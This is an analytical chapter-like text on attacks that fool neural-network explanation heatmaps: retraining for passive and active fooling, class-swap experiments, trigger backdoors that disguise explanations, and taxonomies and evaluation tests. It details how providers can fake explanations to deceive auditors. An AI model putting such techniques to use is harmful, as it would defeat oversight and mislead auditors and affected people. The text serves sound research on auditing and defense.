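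$$2\cdot\tfrac14 - 1\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac14 \quad\text{before,}\qquad -1\cdot\tfrac14 + 2\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac14 \quad\text{after}$$

For a photograph of an elephant without a fire engine, this shortcut would lower the score from ½ to −¼, and the network would no longer recognize elephants. Testing on composites alone would not reveal the problem. A classification loss on ordinary photographs penalizes the shortcut, so retraining has to change the network less directly, such as by making the trunk map active at the wheel's position when both objects are present.

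### Measuring a swap

To decide whether a swap succeeded, Heo and colleagues use the Spearman rank correlation $r$, which compares the order of the pixels in two maps from least to most important. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. The score for the elephant map of image $i$ is

$$t_i^{E} = r\big(h_i^{E}(w),\, h_i^{F}(w_0)\big) - r\big(h_i^{E}(w),\, h_i^{E}(w_0)\big)$$

The score for the new elephant map is its similarity to the old fire engine map minus its similarity to the old elephant map. The score for the new fire engine map works the same way with the classes swapped. Scores range from −2 to 2, and a map counts as fooled if it scores 0.5 or higher.

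Suppose a picture has four pixels in a row, with the elephant on the left and the fire engine on the right. The original elephant map is (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the original fire engine map is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9). The table shows four elephant maps that the retrained network might produce. The last column gives the elephant term of the penalty for this one image, divided by the number of pixels.

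| New elephant map | $r$ with old fire engine map | $r$ with old elephant map | Score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0.445 |
| Average of both (0.5, 0.45, 0.45, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Half-swapped (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.118 |
| Fully swapped (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The half-swapped map is brightest on the fire engine but still bright on the elephant, and its score of 0.4 is just short of the threshold. Averaging the two original maps removes three quarters of the penalty without swapping them, because the penalty squares distances and the average halves the distance to the target. Retraining can therefore remove much of the penalty just by spreading importance over both objects.

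An untouched network can never pass this test, because its maps always score 0 or less, though it could pass the test for location fooling by accident. But a perfect swap can fail. If the two original maps have a rank correlation of $r_0$, a perfect swap scores $1 - r_0$, which is below the threshold whenever $r_0$ exceeds 0.5. Two coarse maps of the same image could easily be that similar if, for instance, both are brightest near the centre. Heo and colleagues don't report these correlations, so it is unclear how many of the failures were unavoidable.

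### Results for the three networks

Heo and colleagues retrained each network once against late-layer LRP and once against Grad-CAM, and tested both versions with three methods. Each cell gives the success rate in percent for the elephant map, then for the fire engine map.

| Network | Retrained against | Grad-CAM | Late-layer LRP | Pixel-level LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Late-layer LRP | 96.5 / 96.5 | 94.5 / 95.0 | 97.0 / 96.0 |
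| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 1.0 / 70.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.5 |
| ResNet50 | Late-layer LRP | 90.5 / 75.0 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 10.7 / 24.3 |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 76.0 / 87.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| DenseNet121 | Late-layer LRP | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 4.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The only nearly complete success is VGG19 retrained against LRP, where all three methods showed the swap on about 95% of the composites. An auditor who distrusted one method and tried another would have got the same false explanation.

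When Heo and colleagues retrained VGG19 to fool Grad-CAM, the fire engine map moved to the elephants on 70% of the composites, but the elephant map moved to the fire engines on only two of the 200. In many composites, both maps probably highlighted the elephants rather than swapping places. In an earlier draft of the paper, which used the same network and method, the fire engine map was the one that moved poorly. Which map fails to move may therefore depend more on the details of the retraining than on the two classes.

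With ResNet50, retraining against LRP fooled Grad-CAM more often than it fooled LRP itself. As in passive fooling, the effect carried over from LRP to Grad-CAM but not the other way. (The rates of 10.7% and 24.3% can't be shares of exactly 200 images, so either some images dropped out or the table contains a slip.)

Active fooling had little measured effect on DenseNet121. Heo and colleagues suggest that their threshold may have been too strict for this model, since its maps did change visibly. They observe that incomplete swaps tended to spread importance over both objects, which the squared penalty would encourage. Such a map is less informative than the original, but it doesn't point at the wrong object.

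In the clearly swapped LRP maps, the elephants had negative relevance for "elephant" and the fire engines had positive relevance. Taken literally, this means that the network recognized an elephant because of the fire engines and in spite of the elephants. The negative values were probably copied from the original map for "fire engine". If the original network treated elephants as evidence against "fire engine", the swap penalty would carry over the minus signs. An auditor might find such a map hard to believe. A swapped Grad-CAM map would look less odd because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero.

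### The cost in accuracy

The six retrained networks lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on average on the ImageNet validation set, about as much as in passive fooling. VGG19 lost 1.1 points when retrained against LRP and 1.2 against Grad-CAM, and ResNet50 lost 1.4 and 0.2. Retraining DenseNet121 gained the provider almost nothing and reduced accuracy the most, by 2.5 and 2.7 points.

A small drop in overall accuracy could hide a large drop on the two swapped classes, since ImageNet has a thousand classes. Heo and colleagues therefore tested the networks on the 50 validation photographs of each swapped class, counting an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's top five. Accuracy on elephants stayed within two percentage points of the original in all six cases. Accuracy on fire engines fell from 94% to 78% for VGG19 retrained against LRP and from 88% to 80% for ResNet50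 retrained against Grad-CAM. In the other four cases, fire-engine accuracy stayed the same or rose.

Heo and colleagues consider the figures close to the originals, given how few photographs there are. That is fair for any single figure, since the largest drop amounts to eight photographs. But the two drops occurred in the two cases where the retraining best swapped the maps it targeted. This could be chance, or a thorough swap may disturb the features that the network uses to recognize fire engines. A provider would want to test this on more than 50 photographs.

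All these figures come from ordinary photographs. Heo and colleagues measured the swap only on the composites, but they don't report whether the networks' class scores on those images stayed the same.

### Why swapping is harder than hiding

Averaged over networks and classes, the maps that the retraining targeted passed the test in 40% of cases for Grad-CAM and 43% for LRP, compared with 87% and 69% for passive fooling. The thresholds differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large and there are good reasons to expect one.

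A swap requires a particular map for each image, which depends on where the objects are and which class the viewer asks about. A fixed frame, or a map that merely differs from the original, is not enough. The network has to find the fire engine to give a false explanation of the elephant. It also has to learn this from 1,100 composites, whereas passive fooling computed its penalty on the whole ImageNet training set.

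Heo and colleagues conjecture that success depends on the complexity of the model, and compare this to an earlier finding about adversarial images, which are images altered to make a network misclassify them. They don't define complexity, and the three networks rank differently depending on the definition. DenseNet121 has the most layers but the fewest weights, about 8 million, compared with roughly 26 million for ResNet50 and 144 million for VGG19. Fewer weights might leave less freedom to change the maps without changing the predictions. The conjecture fits the success rates for LRP, which were about 95% on VGG19, 33% on ResNet50 and 0% on DenseNet121, but not those for Grad-CAM, where ResNet50 was easier to fool than VGG19.

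A weak penalty probably does not explain why active fooling failed on DenseNet121, since Heo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15 for this network and to 2 for the other two. DenseNet121 is also not hard to fool in general, since passive fooling of its Grad-CAM maps succeeded on 73% to 98% of images, depending on the penalty.

### From composites to natural photographs

All the success rates come from one easy pair of classes, elephants and fire engines. The two look very different, and in the composites they occupy separate quarters with straight borders between them. In natural photographs, objects overlap, vary in size and share a background. A reviewer of the paper by Heo and colleagues doubted for these reasons that the experiment showed what it was meant to show, and suggested searching an existing collection for photographs that contain two classes and swapping the explanations for those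 classes. Heo and colleagues left a fuller study of active fooling to future work.

The paper does show one natural photograph, a 1996 picture of a circus elephant pulling a fire engine. The original VGG19 highlights the elephant, and both actively fooled versions highlight the fire engine. The network predicts "Indian elephant", whereas the retraining targeted "African elephant". If the maps are for the predicted class, the swap spread to a closely related class that the penalty did not include. But the example makes the method look more reliable than it was, because it includes the version retrained against Grad-CAM, whose elephant map moved on only 1% of the composites.

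The reviewer's experiment still seems to be missing from the literature. Later researchers retrained networks on natural images, but mostly towards targets that no viewer would mistake for a real explanation. Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, trained networks whose heatmaps are correct until a trigger appears in the image. For photographs of birds the trigger was a popular photo filter, and for chest X-rays it was a moiré pattern, the stripes that appear when someone photographs a screen. In one version of the attack, the trigger moves the heatmap to the border of the image, which they chose because it is unlikely to contain the object. They call this attack "targeted", but by Heo and colleagues' definitions it is passive fooling.

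Their results help to interpret DenseNet121's failure. On the X-rays, this network's Grad-CAM maps moved to the border for 83.7% of the images with the trigger and stayed correct for 99.9% of those without it. Its diagnostic performance on clean images stayed at 0.837, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DenseNet121 can therefore learn to give different kinds of map for different images. It probably failed at the swap because it had to locate a second object, or because of how Heo and colleagues trained and scored it.

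Fang and Choromanska came closer to active fooling on tabular data. They trained a small network to predict credit card defaults, and its gradient explanation normally ranked credit balance and payment history highest. When the applicant's education and marital status were set to "unknown", the explanation ranked sex highest instead. The changed explanation points to a specific wrong reason, but it makes the model look biased, which is the reverse of fair-washing.

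*DiffGradCAM* (2025) also trains networks to highlight the edges of the image, and calls the results "passively-fooled models". The target highlighting is realistically spread out, with the same entropy as the maps of some networks trained with human guidance on where to look, but it is in the wrong place for a convincing explanation.

Changing a network's structure gives more control over the target. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019), the manipulation adds a feature map to the last convolutional layer. This map contains the picture that the provider wants to show, with much larger values than the other maps. The provider then changes the later layers so that the extra map also gets by far the largest Grad-CAM weight. The other maps hardly count in the weighted sum that makes up the heatmap, so the heatmap shows more or less the chosen picture. Even if the extra map could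 be made to respond to fire engines, its weight would dominate for every class, so the heatmaps for "elephant" and "fire engine" would look the same. The second term of the swap penalty is there to prevent this.

A related kind of attack, which also changes the prediction, does produce plausible but false maps on natural images. Baniecki and Biecek describe a "fully disguising" attack in which a trigger changes the network's answer but leaves the heatmap as it was for the original answer, so the map looks normal but doesn't match the new prediction. Researchers tested the method behind it on small photographs and traffic signs. A provider who needs the predictions to stay the same can't use this attack.

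In theory, active fooling could go much further for gradient maps, input times gradient and a basic form of LRP. Anders and colleagues proved that for nearly any choice of target maps, even a different one for each image, some classifier makes the same predictions as the original on all real data and has explanations close to those targets. Their experiments used only the number 42 as a target, so they did not test targets that vary from image to image. The theorem assumes complete freedom in choosing the classifier, so it doesn't guarantee that a provider can reach such a classifier by retraining a particular network on 1,100 composites.

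## Where the line between passive and active fooling runs

Heo and colleagues call fooling passive if the resulting explanation is uninformative and active if it is false. In their experiments, however, they label a network by the penalty they used to retrain it, whatever its heatmaps highlight. Viewers can also mistake an uninformative heatmap for the reason behind a decision, or dismiss a false one. The provider's aim, the heatmap and the viewer's belief therefore do not always match, though they usually do.

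### Withholding, lying and aiming

The difference between passive and active fooling resembles the difference between withholding the truth and lying. Suppose a bank clerk knows that the bank rejected a loan because of the applicant's age. If the clerk refuses to give a reason, the applicant knows that they haven't been told why. If the clerk blames a low income, the applicant leaves with a false belief. A heatmap that highlights the border of a photograph is somewhere in between. It conveys nothing about the network's reasons, but it looks like an explanation, and a viewer who took it literally would believe the network had relied on the border. Passive fooling therefore amounts to withholding only if the viewer can see that the map is useless.

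Active and passive fooling differ more clearly in what the viewer could recover. A perfect swap destroys no information, since anyone who found out about it could switch the elephant and fire engine maps back and read both correctly. But nobody can decode a map that shows the same frame for every image. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) makes a similar point about explanations that exaggerate or play down each feature by a constant factor. These may be far from the truth, yet a classifier trained on enough of them could still recover the right predictions.

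Heo and colleagues themselves compare passive and active fooling to untargeted and targeted attacks on predictions. An untargeted attack makes a network give any wrong answer, and a targeted attack makes it give the wrong answer that the attacker chose. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a 2024 survey of attacks on explanations, adapt these terms to heatmaps and add a third. Let $r$ be the original map of image $x$, $\tilde r$ the manipulated map and $d$ a distance between maps:

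$$\text{untargeted: } \max\, d(\tilde r, r) \qquad \text{targeted: } \min\, d(\tilde r, r_t) \qquad \text{semi-targeted: } \min\, d\big(\tilde r, \mu(r, x)\big)$$

An untargeted attack only moves the explanation map away from the original. A targeted attack aims for one fixed map $r_t$ for every image, while a semi-targeted attack uses a rule $\mu$ to compute a target map for each image. Noppel and Wressnegger give Top-k fooling as an example of an untargeted attack and the class swap as one of a semi-targeted attack.

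Heo and colleagues' comparison of passive and active fooling to untargeted and targeted attacks fails for Location fooling. Location fooling prescribes a fixed map, so it is a targeted attack by these definitions, but they count it as passive. How precisely a provider specifies the new map is therefore a separate question from whether the map is false, since a provider can precisely specify a map that is merely useless.

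### When the picture doesn't match the aim

Center-mass fooling doesn't specify where the importance should go, so if a photograph contains a second object, the importance may land on it by chance. In the earlier four-pixel picture of an elephant and a fire engine, the original maps were (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for "elephant" and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9) for "fire engine". Center-mass fooling might turn the elephant map into (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9).

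The centre of this map has moved from 1.74 to 3.90, which is 72% of the distance from the first pixel to the last. A shift of 10% is enough to count as passive fooling. The map also passes the test for active fooling. Its rank correlation is 0.95 with the old fire engine map and −0.95 with the old elephant map, which gives a score of 1.90 out of 2, far above the threshold of 0.5. This is passive fooling if judged by the penalty, but the picture shows a nearly perfect swap, and a viewer would draw the same false conclusion from it as from a deliberate one.

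Such accidents were probably rare in the experiments, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object. None happened with the photograph of the circus elephant and the fire engine, where Heo and colleagues describe all six passively fooled networks as highlighting uninformative pixels. An auditor sees only the pictures, so they are a better guide to the harm than the penalty is. The penalty is more useful for predicting what a provider can rely on. For example, a provider who wants the fire engine highlighted can't count on Center-mass fooling to do it.

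The opposite mismatch occurs when a swap is incomplete and the importance spreads over both objects, as Heo and colleagues observed. The swap was meant to produce a false explanation, but the resulting map includes the correct object. A viewer might conclude that the network relied on both objects, or that the explanation method is imprecise.

This failure may still be useful to a deceiver. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, consider what different viewers would notice. A viewer with no expertise will accept almost anything. One with some knowledge expects the explanation to match what is visible, such as the dark spots in a picture of skin cancer. An expert will recognize a plainly wrong explanation, so Vadillo and colleagues think only an ambiguous one can mislead an expert, and they suggest highlighting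 several regions or everything equally. They did not test this on viewers, but it is plausible, because an expert who saw only the fire engine highlighted for "elephant" would suspect a fault, while a map that covered both objects could pass for ordinary blur, even though it counts as a failure by Heo and colleagues' measure.

### Flat fields, smileys and nonsense

The heatmaps in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* required no retraining. As described earlier, the researchers added a feature map that dominates the Grad-CAM calculation. The prediction stays the same because the network cancels the extra map's contribution. In the simplest version, every cell of the extra map has the value 100 for every image. For a single cell, the next layer multiplies this by 100 and subtracts 10,000:

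$$100 \times 100 - 10{,}000 = 0$$

The cell adds nothing to the score. But Grad-CAM weights a feature map by how much the score would change if the map changed. This weight is large even though the map never changes. The bank that hid its use of gender behind income and taxes relied on a similar cancellation.

The researchers made three networks whose heatmaps are misleading for every image. The first always produces a flat heatmap, with every region equally important. The second always produces a smiley. In the third, a small untrained network turns each photograph into a meaningless pattern, so the heatmap varies from image to image. This version can change the class scores by at most 0.01. The original VGG-16 network and the third version each classified 71.592% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. The first two versions each classified 71.594% correctly, a difference the researchers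 attribute to rounding.

The flat field is clearly passive fooling, but the smiley is harder to classify. Active fooling has to mean that the map highlights something a viewer could accept as the reason for the network's decision. If highlighting anything the network didn't rely on were enough, even a map that highlights the border of a photograph would be active, and hardly anything would count as passive. A fire engine next to an elephant fits the narrower definition, at least for a viewer who knows little about the network. A smiley that appears on every photograph would only reveal that someone had tampered with the network, so it doesn't fit. Schneider and colleagues similarly criticize the experiment because many of its explanations are easy to recognize as not genuine.

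Whether the meaningless patterns count as passive or active fooling depends on how many maps the viewer sees. Someone who sees one map may think its bright patch shows the reason for the network's decision, especially if the patch covers part of an object by chance. The researchers concede that someone who looks at many maps may realize they are nonsense. The same network could therefore mislead a patient about a single diagnosis but simply fail to inform an auditor who checks a thousand images.

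A company can have reasons other than fair-washing to hide how a network makes decisions. The researchers suggest that it might want to distribute a model without revealing how it works, or to make the model harder for attackers to study. Schneider and colleagues call hiding the decision mechanism to protect intellectual property "obfuscation", and distinguish it from "omission", which hides the use of specific attributes such as race or gender. The two motives can lead to equally uninformative heatmaps.

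### Heatmaps that change when a trigger appears

In a fourth network from the same experiment, the heatmap is normal unless the image contains a small smiley sticker, which it then highlights. Altering the network doesn't change its prediction. On images with three stickers, both the original and the altered network were right 69.0% of the time, slightly less often than on clean images because the stickers cover parts of the picture. On images without stickers, the two networks had the same accuracy and the same heatmaps.

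This is active fooling without a swap, because the map highlights something real in the image that is not the reason for the prediction. The trigger in Fang and Choromanska's experiments produced passive fooling. A trigger therefore determines when the fooling happens, but not which kind. The timing may matter more to an auditor, since the success rate on ordinary images would be close to zero in both cases.

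Other attacks use the trigger to change the prediction as well. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) tests two such attacks on a network that classifies small photographs from CIFAR-10. In a red herring, the heatmap also changes, drawing attention away from the cause of the new prediction. In full disguise, the heatmap stays as it was. When the trigger is added to a photograph of a dog, for instance, the network labels it "automobile", but the heatmap still highlights the dog's head.

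The trigger made the network classify at least 99.6% of the other photographs as automobiles, whichever of three explanation methods the attack was meant to fool. Accuracy on photographs without the trigger stayed between 90.9% and 92.0%, compared with 91.9% for the original network. The attack controlled the heatmaps less consistently. Gradient maps, which consist of scattered bright points, were harder to control than maps from Grad-CAM and a method based on relevance propagation.

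One of the red herrings was a blurred random pattern, the same for every photograph with the trigger. Noppel and colleagues chose it to look uninformative, so that an analyst would blame the explanation method and leave the photograph out of the investigation. As a picture, this is passive fooling, but it works by giving the analyst a false belief about the explanation method rather than about the network's reasons.

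Full disguise fits neither category, because Heo and colleagues measure how far a heatmap departs from the original, and here it doesn't depart at all. The heatmap is misleading because the prediction has changed. Full disguise can still be fair-washing in the broad sense, since it makes an unreliable network look trustworthy. It also defeats software that relies on heatmaps. SentiNet is a defence that uses Grad-CAM to find triggers. From its measurements, a simple classifier could distinguish images with an ordinary trigger from images without one at least 97% of the time. Against full disguise, the classifier was right at most 66.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

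Which attack is more deceptive depends on what the viewer expects to see. Noppel and colleagues also attacked a detector of malicious Android apps, whose explanations list an app's most relevant features instead of showing pictures. Full disguise would be pointless there, because the detector would classify an app as harmless while the explanation listed the features that make it look malicious. The researchers used a red herring instead. When the trigger was present, the detector classified every malicious app as harmless, and the ten features in the explanation had an average overlap of 99.9% with a prepared list of common harmless ones. This is the clearest form of active fooling, because the analyst gets a specific and believable false reason, but the prediction is false too.

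### When an outsider alters the image

Input manipulation raises the same questions about aim and result, and a new one about who benefits. X-Shift, the attack that Babadi and Karimipour tried on CLIP, has an active aim. In one example, the attacker wants the heatmap for a photograph of a bench to highlight the ground while CLIP still labels the image "bench". In the altered image, the heatmap moves from the bench to other parts of the picture.

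The measurements support a weaker claim than the example does. The overlap between the most highlighted patches before and after the attack (0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO) measures how far the map moved from its original position, not whether it moved where the attacker wanted. Only the similarity between the image patches and the target text measures that, and it barely differed between the full attack (0.241) and a version without the main heatmap term (0.236).

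The maps as a whole also changed less than their brightest patches did. In a separate test, the rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack was 0.77 to 0.84. A map that still has a correlation of 0.77 with the original can score at most 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 on Heo and colleagues' measure of a swap, well below 0.5. X-Shift is therefore designed for active fooling, but its typical results look more like a partial disturbance of the original map.

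The attack in *eXIAA* tries to change the heatmap as much as possible and, like Center-mass fooling, has no target for where the new heatmap ends up. It uses only the model's predictions and explanations, not its weights. If the picture shows a dog and the runner-up class is cat, the attack takes the pixels that matter most in a picture of a cat and blends them faintly into the picture of the dog.

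In attacks like these, the provider may be the victim. Babadi and Karimipour imagine an altered X-ray that makes a radiologist's system highlight an irrelevant region even though it correctly diagnoses pneumonia. The radiologist may then doubt the diagnosis. This is the reverse of fair-washing, because a good model looks bad. Vadillo and colleagues mention similar sabotage, in which an altered input makes a lender's model appear to reject an applicant because of race or religion.

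An outsider could still fair-wash a model, since the definition by Aïvodji and colleagues doesn't specify who has to do it. For example, a hospital manager who wants to keep a cheap but biased system might alter the images used to inspect it so that the heatmaps highlight harmless features. The model would then look fairer than it is, even if the company that built it knew nothing about the change. Fair-washing makes a model look better than it deserves, but X-Shift as tested moved heatmaps off the right object, which would mostly make a model look worse. To use it for fair-washing, someone would have to start with a model whose unaltered heatmaps reveal a flaw, which Babadi and Karimipour did not try.

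### Other ways to classify the attacks

Noppel and Wressnegger first classify attacks by what happens to the prediction. An attack can preserve the prediction and alter the explanation, alter the prediction and preserve the explanation, or alter both, which they call a dual attack. All of Heo and colleagues' attacks are of the first type. The table applies the survey's definitions to the attacks above and compares them with the passive/active distinction, which is judged by the picture.

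| Attack | Passive or active | Type | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location fooling | Passive | Prediction-preserving | Targeted |
| Top-k fooling | Passive | Prediction-preserving | Untargeted |
| Class swap | Active | Prediction-preserving | Semi-targeted |
| Meaningless patterns that vary with the image | Passive | Prediction-preserving | Semi-targeted |
| Red herring with a fixed random pattern | Passive | Dual | Targeted |
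| Red herring with a list of harmless features | Active | Dual | Targeted |
| Full disguise | Neither | Explanation-preserving | None |

Passive fooling occurs in all three scopes, so neither classification can replace the other. The survey's classification includes full disguise, which the passive/active pair lacks, but its categories don't depend on whether anyone would believe the picture. A frame, a smiley and a convincing heatmap are all "targeted" if the attacker chooses them in advance. Noppel and Wressnegger do mention that using the genuine heatmap of another image guarantees a plausible target.

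Matching the original model's accuracy is different from agreeing with it on nearly every input. If two models are each wrong on 25% of inputs, but on different ones, they have the same accuracy but disagree on half of all inputs. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, considers accuracy the more sensible standard in most situations, but agreement the better one when the attacker replaces a model that is already in use. People who deal with such a model might notice if their own results changed.

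Noppel's dissertation extends the survey's scheme by adding attacks that ignore the prediction and by treating tampering with the training data as a separate kind of access, which would cover the recoloured images in federated learning. It also points out that the scopes only make sense across many images. From a single heatmap, nobody can tell whether the attacker had one fixed target or used a rule to set the target for each image. An auditor who sees one elephant photograph with the fire engine highlighted can't know whether the network swaps classes or always highlights that corner.

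Schneider and colleagues ask whether the reported prediction is true to the model and whether the explanation is. This gives four combinations, from telling the truth to falsifying both. They also allow for degrees, since an explanation can overstate or understate a feature without hiding it, and they admit a grey area in which an explanation might be deceptive or merely simplified. The passive/active pair has no such scale. For the degree of falsehood they propose a measure called explanation fidelity, where $h^*$ is the honest explanation and $h$ the one the viewer gets:

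$$f = 1 - \frac{\lVert h^* - h \rVert}{\lVert h^* \rVert}$$

As defined, this measure would catch a provider who alters the heatmap but would miss model manipulation entirely. The honest explanation $h^*$ is what a trusted method produces when run on the deceiver's own model. If the deceiver has retrained that model to fool the method, the trusted method produces the misleading heatmap, so $h$ equals $h^*$ and the fidelity is a perfect 1.

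Using the original network's heatmap as $h^*$ would fix this, but the measure still couldn't separate passive from active fooling. Suppose the new map has the same overall brightness (Euclidean norm) as the original but highlights none of the same pixels. Its fidelity is then $1 - \sqrt{2} \approx -0.41$, whether the highlighted pixels show a fire engine or the edge of the photograph. A blank map scores higher, with a fidelity of 0. No distance of this kind can separate the two kinds of fooling, because the difference depends on what the pixels show as well as which ones are bright.

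Schneider and colleagues also tested viewers, which few others in this literature have done. They showed people movie reviews with a prediction, positive or negative, and highlighted the words that supported it. After excluding hasty and uniform answers, they had 140 participants, who had rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the classification was correct. The average was 3.74 for honest cases and 3.58 for deceptive ones, a statistically significant but small difference, so most people were easy to mislead. However, in the paper's deceptive example, an enthusiastic review has the label "negative", with highlighted words to match. The experiment thus seems to have tested false predictions with supporting explanations, which is closer to a dual attack than to active fooling. There was also no group without highlighted words, so the effect of the explanations is unclear.

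Vadillo and colleagues describe a type of explanation between uninformative and false, which can point to something that is relevant to the correct class but is not the main reason. In their example, a lender's model rightly rejects an application but gives a wrong explanation, so the applicant can't fix the actual problem. If the stated reason is a real but minor weakness in the application, every statement in the explanation may be true. This could be safer for fair-washing than an outright lie, because an auditor who checks the stated reason will find that it had some influence.

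These classifications leave open how to treat intent, which is part of Heo and colleagues' definition of active fooling. Noppel discusses developers who add a heatmap penalty for honest reasons. They want the network to use the object rather than the background, so they penalize heatmaps that highlight areas outside the regions people have marked as relevant. The objective is nearly the same as in Location fooling, except that the mask follows the object. The network may learn to rely on the object, or it may keep using the background and learn only to produce the right heatmap. In the second case the developers have fooled themselves, and an auditor examining the network would find the same thing as if they had done it on purpose.

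## In what sense a fooled explanation is false

Developers who penalize heatmaps for honest reasons hope to change what the network relies on, and a dishonest provider could cause the same change by accident. If retraining made a network's elephant score depend on the fire engine, a heatmap highlighting the fire engine would be correct, so the provider would have built a strange network without falsifying its explanation.

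A heatmap can be right without highlighting the object. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a handwritten 3, which differs from an 8 partly because strokes are missing on the left. The fooling success rates can't show whether a fooled map is wrong, because they only compare the new map with an old map or a target. Heo and colleagues raise the objection that a fooled map may be right, and answer it with an experiment that Samek and colleagues designed.

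### The deletion test

The deletion test checks whether the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest really matter to the class score. It destroys small regions of the image one after another, starting with the most important according to the map, and records how far the score falls. If the map is good, the score falls quickly. With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ regions are gone and $f$ for the class score, the result is the average fall over steps 0 to $L$, averaged again over all images:

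$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Samek and colleagues replaced 9-by-9-pixel squares with random colours, up to 100 squares or 15.7% of the image, and compared each map's ordering of the squares with a random order.

Suppose an image has four regions that contribute 6, 3, 1 and 0 to a score of 10. If a map ranks them correctly, deleting the top two in order lowers the score to 4 and then to 1, so the AOPC over two deletions is (0 + 6 + 9)/3 = 5. A random order gives (0 + 2.5 + 5)/3 = 2.5 on average, and the reverse order gives (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.3.

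Heo and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 validation images with two versions of DenseNet121, the original and one whose Grad-CAM maps they had altered by Top-k fooling. They perturbed the images in the order of the original map, in the order of the fooled map and at random. The two networks' curves were almost identical in the original map's order, so the fooled network still depended on the pixels that the original map highlighted. Both curves were lower in the fooled map's order than in random order. Heo and colleagues conclude that the fooled map is a "wrong" interpretation.

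A result below random makes sense for Top-k fooling because the pixels that mattered most come late in the new order, while a random order places some of them early.

The small network from the discussion of Grad-CAM suggests how the map could move while the network kept using the same pixels. Its map had the cells 2, 0, 0 and −1 before the ReLU, and their average, ¼, is the elephant score. Grad-CAM therefore shows correctly which cells of the last layer the score comes from if a network averages that layer's feature maps and adds the averages with weights. DenseNet121 and ResNet50 compute their scores in much this way. But a cell in a late layer combines information from a large part of the photograph, so retraining can move the evidence to another cell while it still comes from the same pixels. The mistake is then in stretching the grid over the photograph and reading its cells as pixels.

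### What the deletion test leaves open

Heo and colleagues report the test only for passive fooling, with one network, one penalty and one explanation method. They don't report it for any class swap, so they never directly tested the explanations that they define as false. There is some indirect evidence that those explanations are false, because the networks with swapped maps still recognized elephants about as well as before in ordinary photographs, which rarely contain fire engines. But the classification loss never included the composites, so the networks could have learned to behave differently on them.

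The test also relies on images unlike any the network has seen. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn that a score may fall only because a damaged image looks unnatural. They found no experiment that could separate this effect from faults in the model or the explanation method. Random deletion partly controls for this effect because it damages the image by the same amount, but a network may react more strongly to noise in some places than others.

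A result below random also doesn't prove that someone tampered with a network. Samek and colleagues tested an unmanipulated scene classifier on photographs from a different collection than its training images. Its gradient maps did worse than random order on these photographs, but better than random on photographs from the training collection, at least for the first deletions. The researchers' explanation was that the photographs from the other collection lay off the data manifold, the thin region of possible inputs that the training images occupy, and that the classifier's derivatives had never been trained properly outside this region.

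*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes one remedy for unnatural images, which is to delete the highlighted pixels from the whole training set, train a new network on the damaged images and measure how much accuracy it loses. This doesn't help with fooling, because it tests whether the pixels contain information about the class, while the auditor wants to know whether the manipulated network uses them.

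Deletion is also only one way to check a map. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight criteria, including AOPC, and proves that, among three of the others, any two can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose, for example, that a score equals the larger of two pixel values, both pixels are 1, and the map highlights only the first. Deleting the first pixel leaves the score at 1, so the map fails the deletion test. Keeping only the first pixel also leaves the score at 1, so the map passes a test of whether the highlighted part is enough.

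Even so, the deletion result is good evidence that Top-k fooling changed DenseNet121's maps much more than it changed what the network used. It doesn't explain why so many explanation methods can be fooled this way.

### Directions that training leaves free

Anders and colleagues explain this by the shape of the data. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels that are always equal, every real image lies on the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$. Any network with the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and weights that add up to 1 gives the same scores on that line, whether the weights are (0.9, 0.1), (0, 1) or (−99, 100). Brightening both pixels by one unit always raises the score by 1. Brightening only one moves the image off the line, where there is no training data to determine how the score changes.

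A photograph has thousands of pixels, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. Training determines how the score changes along the data manifold, but not how it changes in all the other directions. A gradient map includes every direction, so most of the map depends on behaviour that the training data didn't determine. Anders and colleagues think this is also why ordinary gradient maps are so noisy.

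Their theorem makes the argument exact. It assumes that the data lie on a smooth manifold $S$ of dimension $d$ inside a space of $D$ input values, with $d$ much smaller than $D$, and that the derivatives of the original classifier $g$ are bounded. The provider chooses a target map $h^t(x)$ for every input. Then there is another classifier $\tilde g$ with

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{D}\,\lVert h_{\tilde g}(x) - h^t(x)\rVert_2^2 \le \frac{d}{D} \qquad\text{for all } x \in S$$

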